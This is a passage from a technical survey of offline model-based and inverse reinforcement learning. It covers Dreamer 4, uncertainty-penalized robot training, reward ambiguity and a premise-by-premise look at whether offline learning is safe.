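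The data were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, with video, actions and a log of events such as crafting an item. Training had three phases:

1. A network with two billion parameters learned to compress the video and to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The same network learned to predict the players' actions, which is behavior cloning, and to predict rewards for 20 tasks that the researchers had derived from the event log.
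3. The policy practiced inside the model. Each imagined rollout started from a recorded situation, and the policy and the model then took turns producing actions and frames.

In the third phase, training raised the probability of actions that turned out better than the learner's own estimate and lowered the probability of the others. It also kept a frozen copy of the cloned policy and penalized the new policy for departing from it. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

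$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s)},$$

with a weight of 0.3. If the new policy always chose an action that the clone chooses 1% of the time, the divergence would be $\log 100$, or about 4.6. For an action that the clone never takes, it would be infinite. MOPO penalizes doubtful predictions, whereas Dreamer 4 penalizes actions that the players would have been unlikely to take. Both discourage a policy from going far beyond the data.

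In the later training phases, Hafner and colleagues drew half of the sequences from ordinary play and half from play in which a player accomplished one of the tasks. They trained the cloned policy only on the successful half. They trained the dynamics model only on the ordinary half, so that it would not learn only from success and make optimistic predictions.

In testing, the agent played 1,000 60-minute episodes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. A fixed sequence of prompts specified which item it should pursue next.

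| Result | Dreamer 4 | Cloned vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Made an iron pickaxe | 29% of episodes | 11% of episodes |
| Found a diamond | 0.7% of episodes | None |

The cloned model in the table started from Gemma 3, which Google had already trained on text and images. An older agent, cloned from 270,000 hours of online video with computer-generated action labels, rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 used about a hundredth as much data and reached the stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes.

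The two agents had different networks, so planning does not account for all of the difference between 29% and 11%. Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after its practice in the model is a better test. Hafner and colleagues report that practice consistently raised success rates and made the agent reach each item sooner, so planning offline can produce a policy better than a clone of the same data. That does not mean the policy outperforms the people in the recordings, as the Stanford helicopter did. An experienced player takes 20 minutes on average to find a diamond, while Dreamer 4 found one in about seven of its thousand hours. With so few successes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%.

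The model's accuracy is one likely limit. A person playing inside it could complete 14 of 16 short tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model tested. But the model retained only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes became unclear or changed. Failure in Minecraft also does no real damage, even when an agent fails to find a diamond in 993 of 1,000 episodes, so the result provides little evidence of how safe the method would be on a physical machine.

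### On physical robots

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used the penalized reward to train walking policies offline, then ran them on two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. As far as they know, this was the first use of uncertainty-penalized offline planning for full-scale tasks on a physical robot.

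The model takes the last 32 observations as input and has five prediction heads that share one network. The uncertainty $u$ is the variance among the five predictions. The robot acts 50 times a second, so the six million recorded steps amount to about 33 hours of data. Policy training then ran 4,096 imagined rollouts at once, each 100 steps (two seconds) long, for up to 2,500 rounds. That is at most about a billion steps, or about 237 days of continuous walking.

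In simulated tests, planning without a penalty caused falls and collisions in the walking tasks. It did less harm when a robot arm had to reach for a point and the data covered the task well. Rewards were highest with data from a mixture of weak and strong policies, and about as high with data from a fully trained expert. Li and colleagues say that expert data tend to make the policy fit a narrow set of conditions.

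The researchers also collected about an hour of data, or 180,000 steps, on the real ANYmal. An existing walking policy drove the robot while software rejected any command that would have taken it outside a marked area. The recordings contain no falls or collisions. This narrow coverage was partly an advantage, because the penalty discouraged the new policy from leaving the conditions that the model predicted well.

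But the penalty did not make learning fully stable, and the real recordings lacked labels for when a foot or knee touched the ground, which the reward calculation needs. Li and colleagues therefore added data from a physics simulator, and the policies that beat ordinary reinforcement learning in simulation came from models trained on both kinds of data. A physics simulator contains much engineering knowledge about how the robot moves, so this result does not show how well a model trained only on recordings would work.

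The weight $\lambda$ also needed tuning. With a small weight, the policy did well in the model but badly in the test environment, and with a large one it barely moved. A weight of 1 worked well, but an engineer who can't try the policy on the real system has to choose the weight in some other way.

Other robot work has returned to testing on real machines. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) trained a model on recordings from a real robot and then continued training with new data from the robot. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a one-wheeled robot that learned to race while its model was retrained after each round of driving. It substantially outperformed a conventional controller after only 11 minutes on the real machine, but during that time it was running unfinished policies.

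### Whether to penalize uncertainty at all

A penalty on uncertain predictions discourages untried actions, including some that would turn out well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues for a Bayesian approach instead, which gives each plausible model of the dynamics a probability and looks for the policy with the best average return over all of them.

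Their simplest example has two slot machines. The recordings show only the first, which pays out half the time. A learner with a large enough penalty plays it forever. The Bayesian learner tries the second machine a few times and settles on whichever pays better. Suppose it plays 100 times and ten tries are enough to tell which machine is better. If the second machine pays 90% of the time, the learner wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays 10% of the time, the learner still wins about 46 times.

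For this to work, the policy must remember what has happened and adjust its behavior. The training is offline, but the finished policy explores on the real system. That exploration is worth the risk with slot machines, where a bad try loses half a point on average. It would not be worth the risk if the second machine were replaced by a helicopter maneuver that might end in a crash, unless the plausible models included the crash and its full penalty.

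Ni and colleagues' full method, NEUBAY, plans 64 to 512 steps ahead, much further than most earlier methods. Methods of this kind usually simulate a few steps and then add an estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, that estimate is weighted at 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. Long rollouts therefore reduce overestimation without a penalty, but they also give the model's errors more time to grow. To limit those errors, NEUBAY ends a rollout when the predictions of the models in its ensemble differ too much, but unlike MOReL, it adds no penalty for stopping.

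Across 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. Good expert demonstrations are the opposite case, since they already contain the best actions and exploring does more harm than good.

Two related methods differ in how much pessimism they keep. In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate each imagined step with a model drawn at random from the ensemble, giving more weight to models that agree with the learner's current value estimates. They call the method "pessimism-free", but it still penalizes departing from a reference policy, much as Dreamer 4 does. In *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, Lin, Wang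 and Zheng (2026) keep an adjustable amount of pessimism by averaging only over the models that give the lowest values.

Suppose five models estimate a shortcut's value at 15, 14, 13, 6 and 2 points, and the known route is worth 9. A Bayesian planner averages all five values, gets 10, and takes the shortcut. A planner that averages only the three lowest values gets 7, or less if it gives the lowest ones more weight, and stays on the known route. A planner that considers only the worst case, 2, also stays on it.

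Recent results also support worst-case planning. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, from the same 2026 conference as NEUBAY, trains the policy against a model that adapts to make the policy perform badly. It reports the best results on twelve noisy simulated-movement tasks and three simulated fusion-reactor control tasks.

Benchmark results cannot settle this dispute for machines that can break. Benchmarks usually score average return, which Bayesian methods are designed to maximize, and a simulated robot can restart undamaged after a fall. The methods are also more alike than their labels suggest. Even those without an explicit uncertainty penalty cut rollouts short or keep the policy near a reference, so they differ mostly in how, and how strongly, they restrain the planner.

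### When the models agree and are wrong

Most of these methods use an ensemble to measure uncertainty or to represent the range of plausible models. Frauenknecht and colleagues defend this approach, arguing that disagreement between the models is a good guide to error if the models are flexible enough. Their illustrations show disagreement and error both increasing with distance from the data. Li and colleagues also found that disagreement closely followed the model's error over long rollouts on ANYmal.

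Both groups worked with measurements such as joint angles and speeds. World models that predict images usually work with a compressed internal code, and the evidence that disagreement between models reveals their errors is weaker there. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of network used in earlier versions of Dreamer. Disagreement reflected uncertainty about individual predictions, but not the error that built up over a long imagined rollout. The rollouts tended to drift back toward familiar codes, where the models agreed, even as they moved further from what the real system would have done.

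Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured the problem in physical units. They trained three models on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, then changed the simulation partway through. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, while disagreement among the models fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary attempts went off in only 2% on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

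The models had access to the pusher's speed and made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, so they could not detect that the floor had changed. All three had this failure, so Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Comparing each prediction with the next real image did reveal the change, because the prediction error doubled. But this check works only after the robot has acted, and a planner needs the warning before then. The experiment covers one simulated task and three fairly lightly trained models, though Khan and Šiljak confirmed the same failure in the original developers' fully trained model.

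Training on successful demonstrations could produce a shared error of the same kind. In the delivery example, suppose that every model had been trained on recordings without failures and predicted about 15 points for the shortcut, with an uncertainty of only 0.1. At $\lambda = 5$ the shortcut would score 14.5, and the planner would take it. A Bayesian average over the same models would be 15, and the worst case among them would be only slightly lower.

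## Inferring what the expert is aiming at

The planning methods in the last section need a reward as well as a model, but for many tasks nobody can write down the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would make the expert's recorded behavior optimal.

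In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell considered both the case where the learner knows the expert's whole policy and the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of trajectories.

A reward can still apply when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng note that repeating a recorded highway drive would fail because the traffic is different each time. A preference for keeping one's distance from other cars applies in any traffic.

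### Matching the expert's averages

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm assumes that the designer can list $k$ features of a state, each between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane. It also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected totals of the features over an attempt:

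$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right].$$

(Abbeel and Ng also discount later steps, which changes nothing important here.) The expected return is then the same weighted sum of these totals, $U(\pi) = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If the weights have length at most 1, then

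$$|U(\pi) - U(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E))| \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|,$$

so a policy whose feature expectations are within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The learner can aim for this without knowing $w$.

The algorithm requires the dynamics and a planner that can find the best policy for any given reward. It works as follows:

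1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$ by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy to start with and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and return to step 2.

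Each new policy is optimal for the current weights, so under those weights it scores at least as high as the expert, while all the earlier policies score lower. Mixing in some of the new policy therefore brings the best available mixture closer to $\mu_E$. Abbeel and Ng prove that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round, so the loop has to end.

Suppose the features are progress and near-collisions, and the expert averages 6 units of progress and 1 near-collision per drive, written (6, 1). The algorithm starts with a slow policy that averages (4, 0). The expert exceeds it by (2, 1), so the weights that best separate them point in that direction and are about (0.89, 0.45). Under these weights, the slow policy scores 3.6 and the expert 5.8. Suppose the planner's best policy is a fast one that averages (8, 2) and scores 8.0. When step 2 runs again, the expert differs from the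 slow policy by (2, 1) and from the fast one by (−2, −1). No weights give the expert a higher score than both, so the margin is zero and the loop stops.

The designer can now inspect the two policies and choose one. At least one must be as good as the expert under the true weights. Alternatively, the designer can toss a coin before each drive and use the fast policy on heads and the slow one on tails. This averages (6, 1), the same as the expert. If one near-collision cancels one unit of progress, both the expert and the coin-toss policy score 5. If it cancels three units, both score 3.

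The reward the algorithm used along the way wrongly gave near-collisions a positive weight. Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends on matching the features, not on recovering the reward.

### What the averages hide

Matching the expert's averages does not limit how much worse than the expert a single run can be. The coin-tosser matches them without ever driving like the expert. Suppose the expert has exactly one near-collision on every drive, and a driver loses the license after two in a single drive. The coin-tosser loses the license on the first heads, and the expert never does. The theorem still holds, because a penalty for the *second* near-collision is not a weighted sum of the two features. A third feature that counts drives with two or more near-collisions would reveal the difference, since it averages 0 for the expert and 0.5 for the coin-tosser, but the designer has to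 think of it beforehand.

The theorem also sets a number of demonstrations. To keep the loss below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With 15 features, a 5% loss and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 77,000 demonstrations. This number does not depend on the number of states, which is the method's main advantage over a table of copied actions. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 16,384 cells divided into 64 blocks, with one feature per block. Their algorithm needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than a learner that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one and guessed elsewhere. However, their algorithm had the grid's dynamics, which the copying learner did not use.

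"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its algorithm in a driving simulator with 15 features, using only one two-minute demonstration for each driving style. One of the researchers demonstrated five styles, including "nice", which avoided collisions, and "nasty", which hit as many cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced all five. In the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learner, so the learner collided slightly more. In another style, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored other cars, and the algorithm gave collisions a small positive weight in the reward it inferred.

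### Beating the expert with prior knowledge

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that a learner that matches the expert's features will do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". They recast the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the feature weights, and the learner's payoff is its return minus the expert's. The designer must say in advance whether each feature is good or bad, so the opponent can use only weights with the correct sign.

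Suppose the driving example includes a careful policy that scores (7, 0.5). It makes more progress than the expert with fewer near-collisions, so it is better under all permitted weights. Feature matching gives the learner no reason to prefer this policy, but in the game the policy guarantees a positive payoff.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm begins with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, plans again, and finally mixes all the policies equally. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with $k \log k$. Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in their own driving simulator, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road.

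| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game, with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

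The last two rows are identical. When the expert was bad, the learner's good driving came entirely from the designer's statement that collisions and leaving the road are bad. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include it twice, once with each sign. If every feature appears twice, the method goes back to matching the expert, with no guarantee of improvement.

### Maximum entropy and adversarial imitation

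Many different policies can have the expert's feature expectations. *Maximum entropy* inverse reinforcement learning selects the most random of them, on the grounds that any more definite choice would add assumptions that the data do not support. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called one version of it the most popular formulation of the problem at the time. The resulting policy has the form

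$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now plus the value of what follows. If one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other, the model expects the expert to choose it 88% of the time, and if they are worth the same, 50%. An occasional poor choice by the expert no longer rules out the true reward, as it would if the learner assumed perfect behavior. The learner can also fit the reward by maximum likelihood, as behavior cloning fits a policy.

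Economists had developed nearly the same model in a different way, and they call it *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust explain that in this model people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the analyst cannot observe everything they can. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Route planning suits the method because a road map already supplies most of the dynamics.

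*Adversarial imitation* replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network, so designers no longer have to list features. It alternates between training the network to tell the expert's trajectories from the learner's and using reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce trajectories that the network scores as the expert's. But Jarboui and Perchet (2021) point out in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both steps need fresh trajectories from the learner's current policy, which a fixed dataset cannot provide.

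Running the policy lets the learner practice recovering from its own mistakes. But Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it also brings back the exploration problem that demonstrations were supposed to remove. In their example, the task is a tree with a left and a right branch at every step, and the expert always goes left. Early in training, the inferred reward may mistakenly put a point on some other leaf. To find that point, a learner optimizing this reward has to search a tree that doubles in width with every step.

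Wu and colleagues reduce the search by planning pessimistically, so that the learner stays near states in the data, but their method still runs each new policy to collect more data. A simpler remedy in the same paper adds the expert's recordings to the learner's training data. On four simulated robots, it took between 700,000 and 1.5 million steps of practice to reach 90% of the expert's performance, which would be a lot for a machine that can crash.

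### Many rewards explain the same behavior

Suppose an expert operates a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, and always sends it through the corridor, which takes 5 minutes, instead of the lobby, which takes 8. Every reward in the table explains this choice perfectly. The last column gives the best route under each reward if building work slows the corridor to 20 minutes.

| Reward | Best route now | Best route after the change |
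|---|---|---|
| −1 for each minute | Corridor | Lobby |
| −50 for entering the lobby | Corridor | Corridor |
| 0 for the expert's usual action, −1 for any other | Corridor | Corridor |
| 0 for everything | Either | Either |

Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy* and regarded it as a key issue in every version of the problem. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) stress in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that even infinitely many demonstrations leave the reward underdetermined, because they show only that the expert's policy is best, not how good the other policies are.

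Researchers have dealt with this in several ways. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb, choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This excludes the all-zero reward, but there is no particular reason to expect it to find the true one. Others keep the whole set of compatible rewards and postpone the choice. A third approach is to observe the expert in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that demonstrations from maximum entropy experts in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward. For example, watching the operator during the building work would distinguish between the first two rows of the table.

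All of this assumes that the expert is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The operator may want to save time and be good at it, want to waste time and be so bad at it as to always choose the quickest route, or want nothing and act from habit. These accounts predict the same behavior in every building, so no change of environment can separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem. The second account is hardly more complicated than the first, since it only reverses both the goal and the competence. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about how people fall short of their aims, which it cannot get from observation alone.

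To infer a pilot's intended path from several flights, the Stanford group assumed that whatever varied between flights was error and whatever stayed the same was intended. A mistake the pilot made every time would therefore have become part of the inferred path.

An assumption of this kind can mislead even when it is nearly right. Suppose an expert can take a prize worth 1 point now or a larger one ten steps later, and takes the small one. If the expert discounts the future by 10% per step, the later prize might be worth up to 2.87 points. A learner that assumes a 1% discount will infer that it is worth at most 1.11. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyzed how far an expert's behavior can depart from the learner's model before the inferred reward becomes badly inaccurate. They covered the standard models, including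 perfect optimality and maximum entropy, and concluded that even very mild departures can produce very large errors.

### When a good policy is enough

A policy can be good even if the inferred reward is wrong, as long as the policy only has to match the expert on the same system, as measured by the listed features. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers this case, and the driving example supported it. A wrong reward becomes a problem when someone uses it for anything more.

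The building work is one such case, because the wrong reward sends the robot down a corridor that now takes 20 minutes. The opposite error could be worse. If the operator was avoiding people in the lobby and the robot inferred a dislike of delay, it would now drive into the crowd. Economists infer rewards mainly to predict behavior under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily and consistently that past data contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. The researchers inferred car owners' preferences and used them to predict that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline would leave most Danes better off. The accuracy of that prediction depends on the accuracy of the inferred preferences. Wu and colleagues add that methods which learn long-run values instead of an explicit reward may not transfer to other environments,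 because those values depend on the dynamics.

The other case is heavy optimization of the inferred reward. In the driving example, the weights (0.89, 0.45) did no harm because the algorithm used them for one round and then checked the result against the expert's averages. Suppose an engineer keeps the weights and gives them to a stronger planner, which finds a reckless policy with 9 units of progress and 12 near-collisions. Under these weights, that policy scores 13.4, compared with 5.8 for the expert. The planner can go this far wrong because it maximizes the inferred reward without having to match the expert's averages.

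One reason to infer rewards, according to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), is that it is extremely hard to write a reward that nobody can maximize in an unintended way. But a planner can exploit errors in an inferred reward as easily as errors in a handwritten one, and it can exploit errors in a learned model at the same time.

### Reward and dynamics from the same recordings

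Abbeel and Ng gave their learner the dynamics, and adversarial imitation samples from them by running the policy. In *offline* inverse reinforcement learning, the learner is not given the dynamics and cannot run the policy, so it must estimate both the reward and the dynamics from fixed data.

Syed and Schapire sketched a way to do this in 2007. The learner estimates the dynamics for the states and actions that appear often in the expert's demonstrations, and in its model every other action leads to a "dead state". It then runs their game inside this model. The dead state resembles the HALT state in MOReL, which came 13 years later. The method works if the expert has visited each retained state and action often enough, and in their bound the required number of visits grows with the square of the number of states.

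Errors in the dynamics model can distort the inferred reward as well as the plan. To infer a reward, the learner compares what the expert did with the alternatives, and it relies on the dynamics model to predict where those would have led. Suppose a driver always takes a paved road that needs 10 minutes. The learned model predicts that a gravel shortcut would take 5, but a flood has closed it. If the driver cared only about time, with a penalty of one point per minute, the maximum entropy model would assign the shortcut a probability of 99%. To lower that to 5%, the learner must infer that the driver dislikes this stretch of gravel as much as 8 extra minutes of driving. It may then wrongly apply the same penalty to every other gravel road.

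Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, address this with pessimism and a two-level optimization. They first fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the recorded transitions and derive an uncertainty penalty from it, much as MOPO does. At the lower level, the learner finds the policy that is best in the learned model under the current reward estimate minus the penalty. At the upper level, it adjusts the reward estimate to maximize the probability that this policy gives to the expert's recorded actions.

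If the data contain few trips on the shortcut and the penalty for taking it is 8 points, the lower level already avoids it, so the upper level doesn't have to infer that the driver dislikes gravel. The same mechanism can hide a real dislike, since the penalty would explain the driver's avoidance equally well. It also fails if every model in the ensemble makes the same confident mistake about the shortcut.

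Finding the best policy again after every small change to the reward would take too long, so Zeng and colleagues alternate between improving the policy a little and adjusting the reward a little. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the direction of each adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}\left[\sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

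with later steps again discounted. The expert's totals come from the recordings and the learner's from rollouts in the model. The adjustments stop when the two are equal, so this is feature matching again, except that the learner matches the expert in its own model of the world.

They prove that the data need to cover only the states and actions that the expert visits. This is possible despite the ambiguity of rewards because the guarantee concerns the policy. In the states that the expert visits, the learner's action probabilities will be close to those of the best-fitting policy. The reward is not guaranteed to be correct anywhere else.

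The experiments used three simulated robots. The expert data were the same throughout, but the transitions for fitting the dynamics came from three different sources. The table gives each result as a share of the expert's score.

| Robot | Behavior cloning | Transitions from a mediocre policy | Transitions from a mediocre policy's training | Transitions from mediocre and expert policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
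| Hopper | 80% | 70% | 87% | 95% |
| HalfCheetah | 37% | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| Walker2d | 43% | 74% | 74% | 78% |

The method beat cloning in eight of nine cases, often by a wide margin, and lost on Hopper when the transitions came only from a mediocre policy. The comparison is not quite even, because the cloned policy used only the expert's demonstrations, while the method also used a large set of transitions that had to be collected by running other policies on the robot. Zeng and colleagues also used a reward inferred from one dataset to score the transitions in another, then planned with those scores, and got similar results. Both datasets came from the same robot with the same dynamics, so this is not evidence that the reward would still work if the dynamics changed.

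### What fixed data can establish about a reward

In a second 2024 paper, *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli asked how much a learner can in principle know about the reward from offline data. To decide whether a reward makes the expert's policy optimal, the learner has to compare that policy with every alternative, which requires the outcomes of actions that nobody recorded. The three conclude that the full set of compatible rewards cannot be learned unless the data cover everything.

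They therefore estimate two other sets. The smaller contains only rewards that make the expert optimal however the unrecorded actions might turn out, and the larger contains every reward that could make the expert optimal. The true set lies between them, and the gap narrows as coverage improves. In the gravel example, if nobody has recorded a trip on the shortcut, "−1 for each minute" is in the larger set because the shortcut may be slow, but not in the smaller one because it may be fast.

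They also give a negative result for data that come only from a deterministic expert. Such data contain outcomes only for the expert's actions, so any other action might lead to the best possible state. Apart from trivial rewards such as zero, the only rewards certain to favor the expert are those that penalize departures from the expert's actions heavily enough to outweigh this possibility. Planning with such a reward amounts to copying the expert, which behavior cloning does more simply.

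Other theoretical work accepts a weaker goal. Zhao and colleagues, in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), lower the inferred reward wherever the transitions are uncertain, which makes the expert's policy nearly optimal. Lazzati and colleagues say this works with partial coverage only if the policy that collected the data was close enough to the expert's. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) instead describes the candidate rewards by linear inequalities. This gives the set a much simpler shape and requires a comparable amount of data.

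Several recent methods don't use a dynamics model. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) drops Zeng and colleagues' world model and learns long-run values directly from the recordings, with a penalty that keeps the values of unrecorded actions low. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) also avoids estimating transitions, and aims to recover a reward precise enough to train a new policy after the dynamics change. To identify the reward, it relies on a normalization, which in economics usually means fixing the reward of one action in every state. The fixed values cannot be checked against the recordings. Removing the model eliminates one source of error but adds no information about what unrecorded actions would have done. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls this inability to explore alternatives the most notable difficulty of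 the offline setting.

The remaining option is to put more information into the dataset. In *TROFI* (2025), people rank recorded trajectories from worse to better. The learner infers a reward from the rankings, uses it to score every recorded step, and applies an ordinary offline method. The rankings give the learner information about suboptimal behavior, which expert demonstrations lack. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with a stated limit on how far from optimal they are, and looks for a reward consistent with all the limits. Someone has to supply those limits, which are assumptions about competence of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

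*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead varies the environment, choosing the dynamics under which to observe the expert so that the demonstrations reveal as much as possible about the reward. One version chooses the whole sequence of environments before the expert gives any demonstrations, for cases where the expert's time is scarce or each environment is costly to set up. The learner then works from a fixed set of demonstrations, but someone must first build all the environments and the expert must perform the task in each.

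## The argument that it is safer, premise by premise

García and Fernández's phrase "off-line and, hence, safe" condenses an argument with four premises:

1. Exploration causes harm while the machine is learning.
2. People can gather demonstrations without that harm.
3. The learner need not act until it is ready.
4. The finished policy is about as safe as the expert.

A harmless training process can still produce a dangerous policy, so the conclusion needs all four.

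### Harm from exploring

Exploration can cause harm, and García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods ignore the risk of the actions they try. But some methods explore more carefully, and a fair comparison with learning from demonstrations should include them.

In *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) gives an algorithm that requires the designer to supply a simplified model of everything that affects safety. The algorithm can then move from a cautious policy to a more ambitious one, and Simão proves that it stays within its safety limits throughout training if the model is right.

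*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, Dyna-SAuR, that requires only a definition of failure and some initial data. It fits an ensemble of dynamics models to the data and trains a *safety filter* inside these models. When the filter rejects an action the policy proposes, it substitutes the closest action it accepts. The filter learns to avoid failures and also places where the models' predictions are too uncertain. The policy then practices on the system with the filter in place. The new data make the models reliable in more places, so the next filter can be less strict.

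Dyna-SAuR was tested only in simulation, where it had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three other methods, two of which also had safety mechanisms. When the task was to move a cart with a balanced pole to a goal at the edge of its permitted range, Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per training run. These counts exclude any failures while collecting the initial data.

Careful exploration may therefore cause little harm. But unlike offline learning, it still carries some risk during training, and a single failure can destroy a helicopter.

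### The crash in manual flight

The Stanford group's first helicopter crash counts against the claim that people can gather demonstrations harmlessly. Abbeel and Ng mention it in a footnote as an example of the harm exploration can do, but the expert pilot, not a learning algorithm, was pushing the controls to their extremes.

One can reply that the pilot was not demonstrating a maneuver. Recording people at a task they would do anyway, such as driving to work, adds almost no risk. This is a good reply for behavior cloning, which needs only ordinary performances. It is weaker for methods that need more varied data, such as the pilot's step inputs for the helicopter model or the deliberate disturbances used in noise injection, because collecting those data resembles exploration.

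Precautions during data collection can also remove useful information. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of operators who stop a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The recording ends in a state that looks safe, but the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle without the intervention. A learner that treats every recorded state as safe will misjudge that final state.

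### Knowing when a policy is ready

An offline learner can train for as long as necessary while the expert keeps doing the job. But it is hard to tell from recordings alone when the policy is good enough to use.

Training produces many candidate policies, because the designer has to choose settings such as the weight of a penalty and when to stop, and these choices affect safety. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tracked two versions of an offline method during training on two simulated tasks. One version stayed below the safety limit, while the other exceeded it several times. The researchers could see this because they had a simulator to test in. Error on held-back demonstrations is not a reliable substitute for such tests, since Simchowitz and colleagues found that it can fall while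 control gets worse.

*Offline policy evaluation* tries to estimate a new policy's return from attempts made by another policy. The simplest method reweights the recorded attempts:

$$\hat{U}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}\right) G_i,$$

where $\pi_b$ is the recorded policy and $G_i$ the total reward of attempt $i$. An attempt counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely to produce it. The estimate is right on average if the recorded policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

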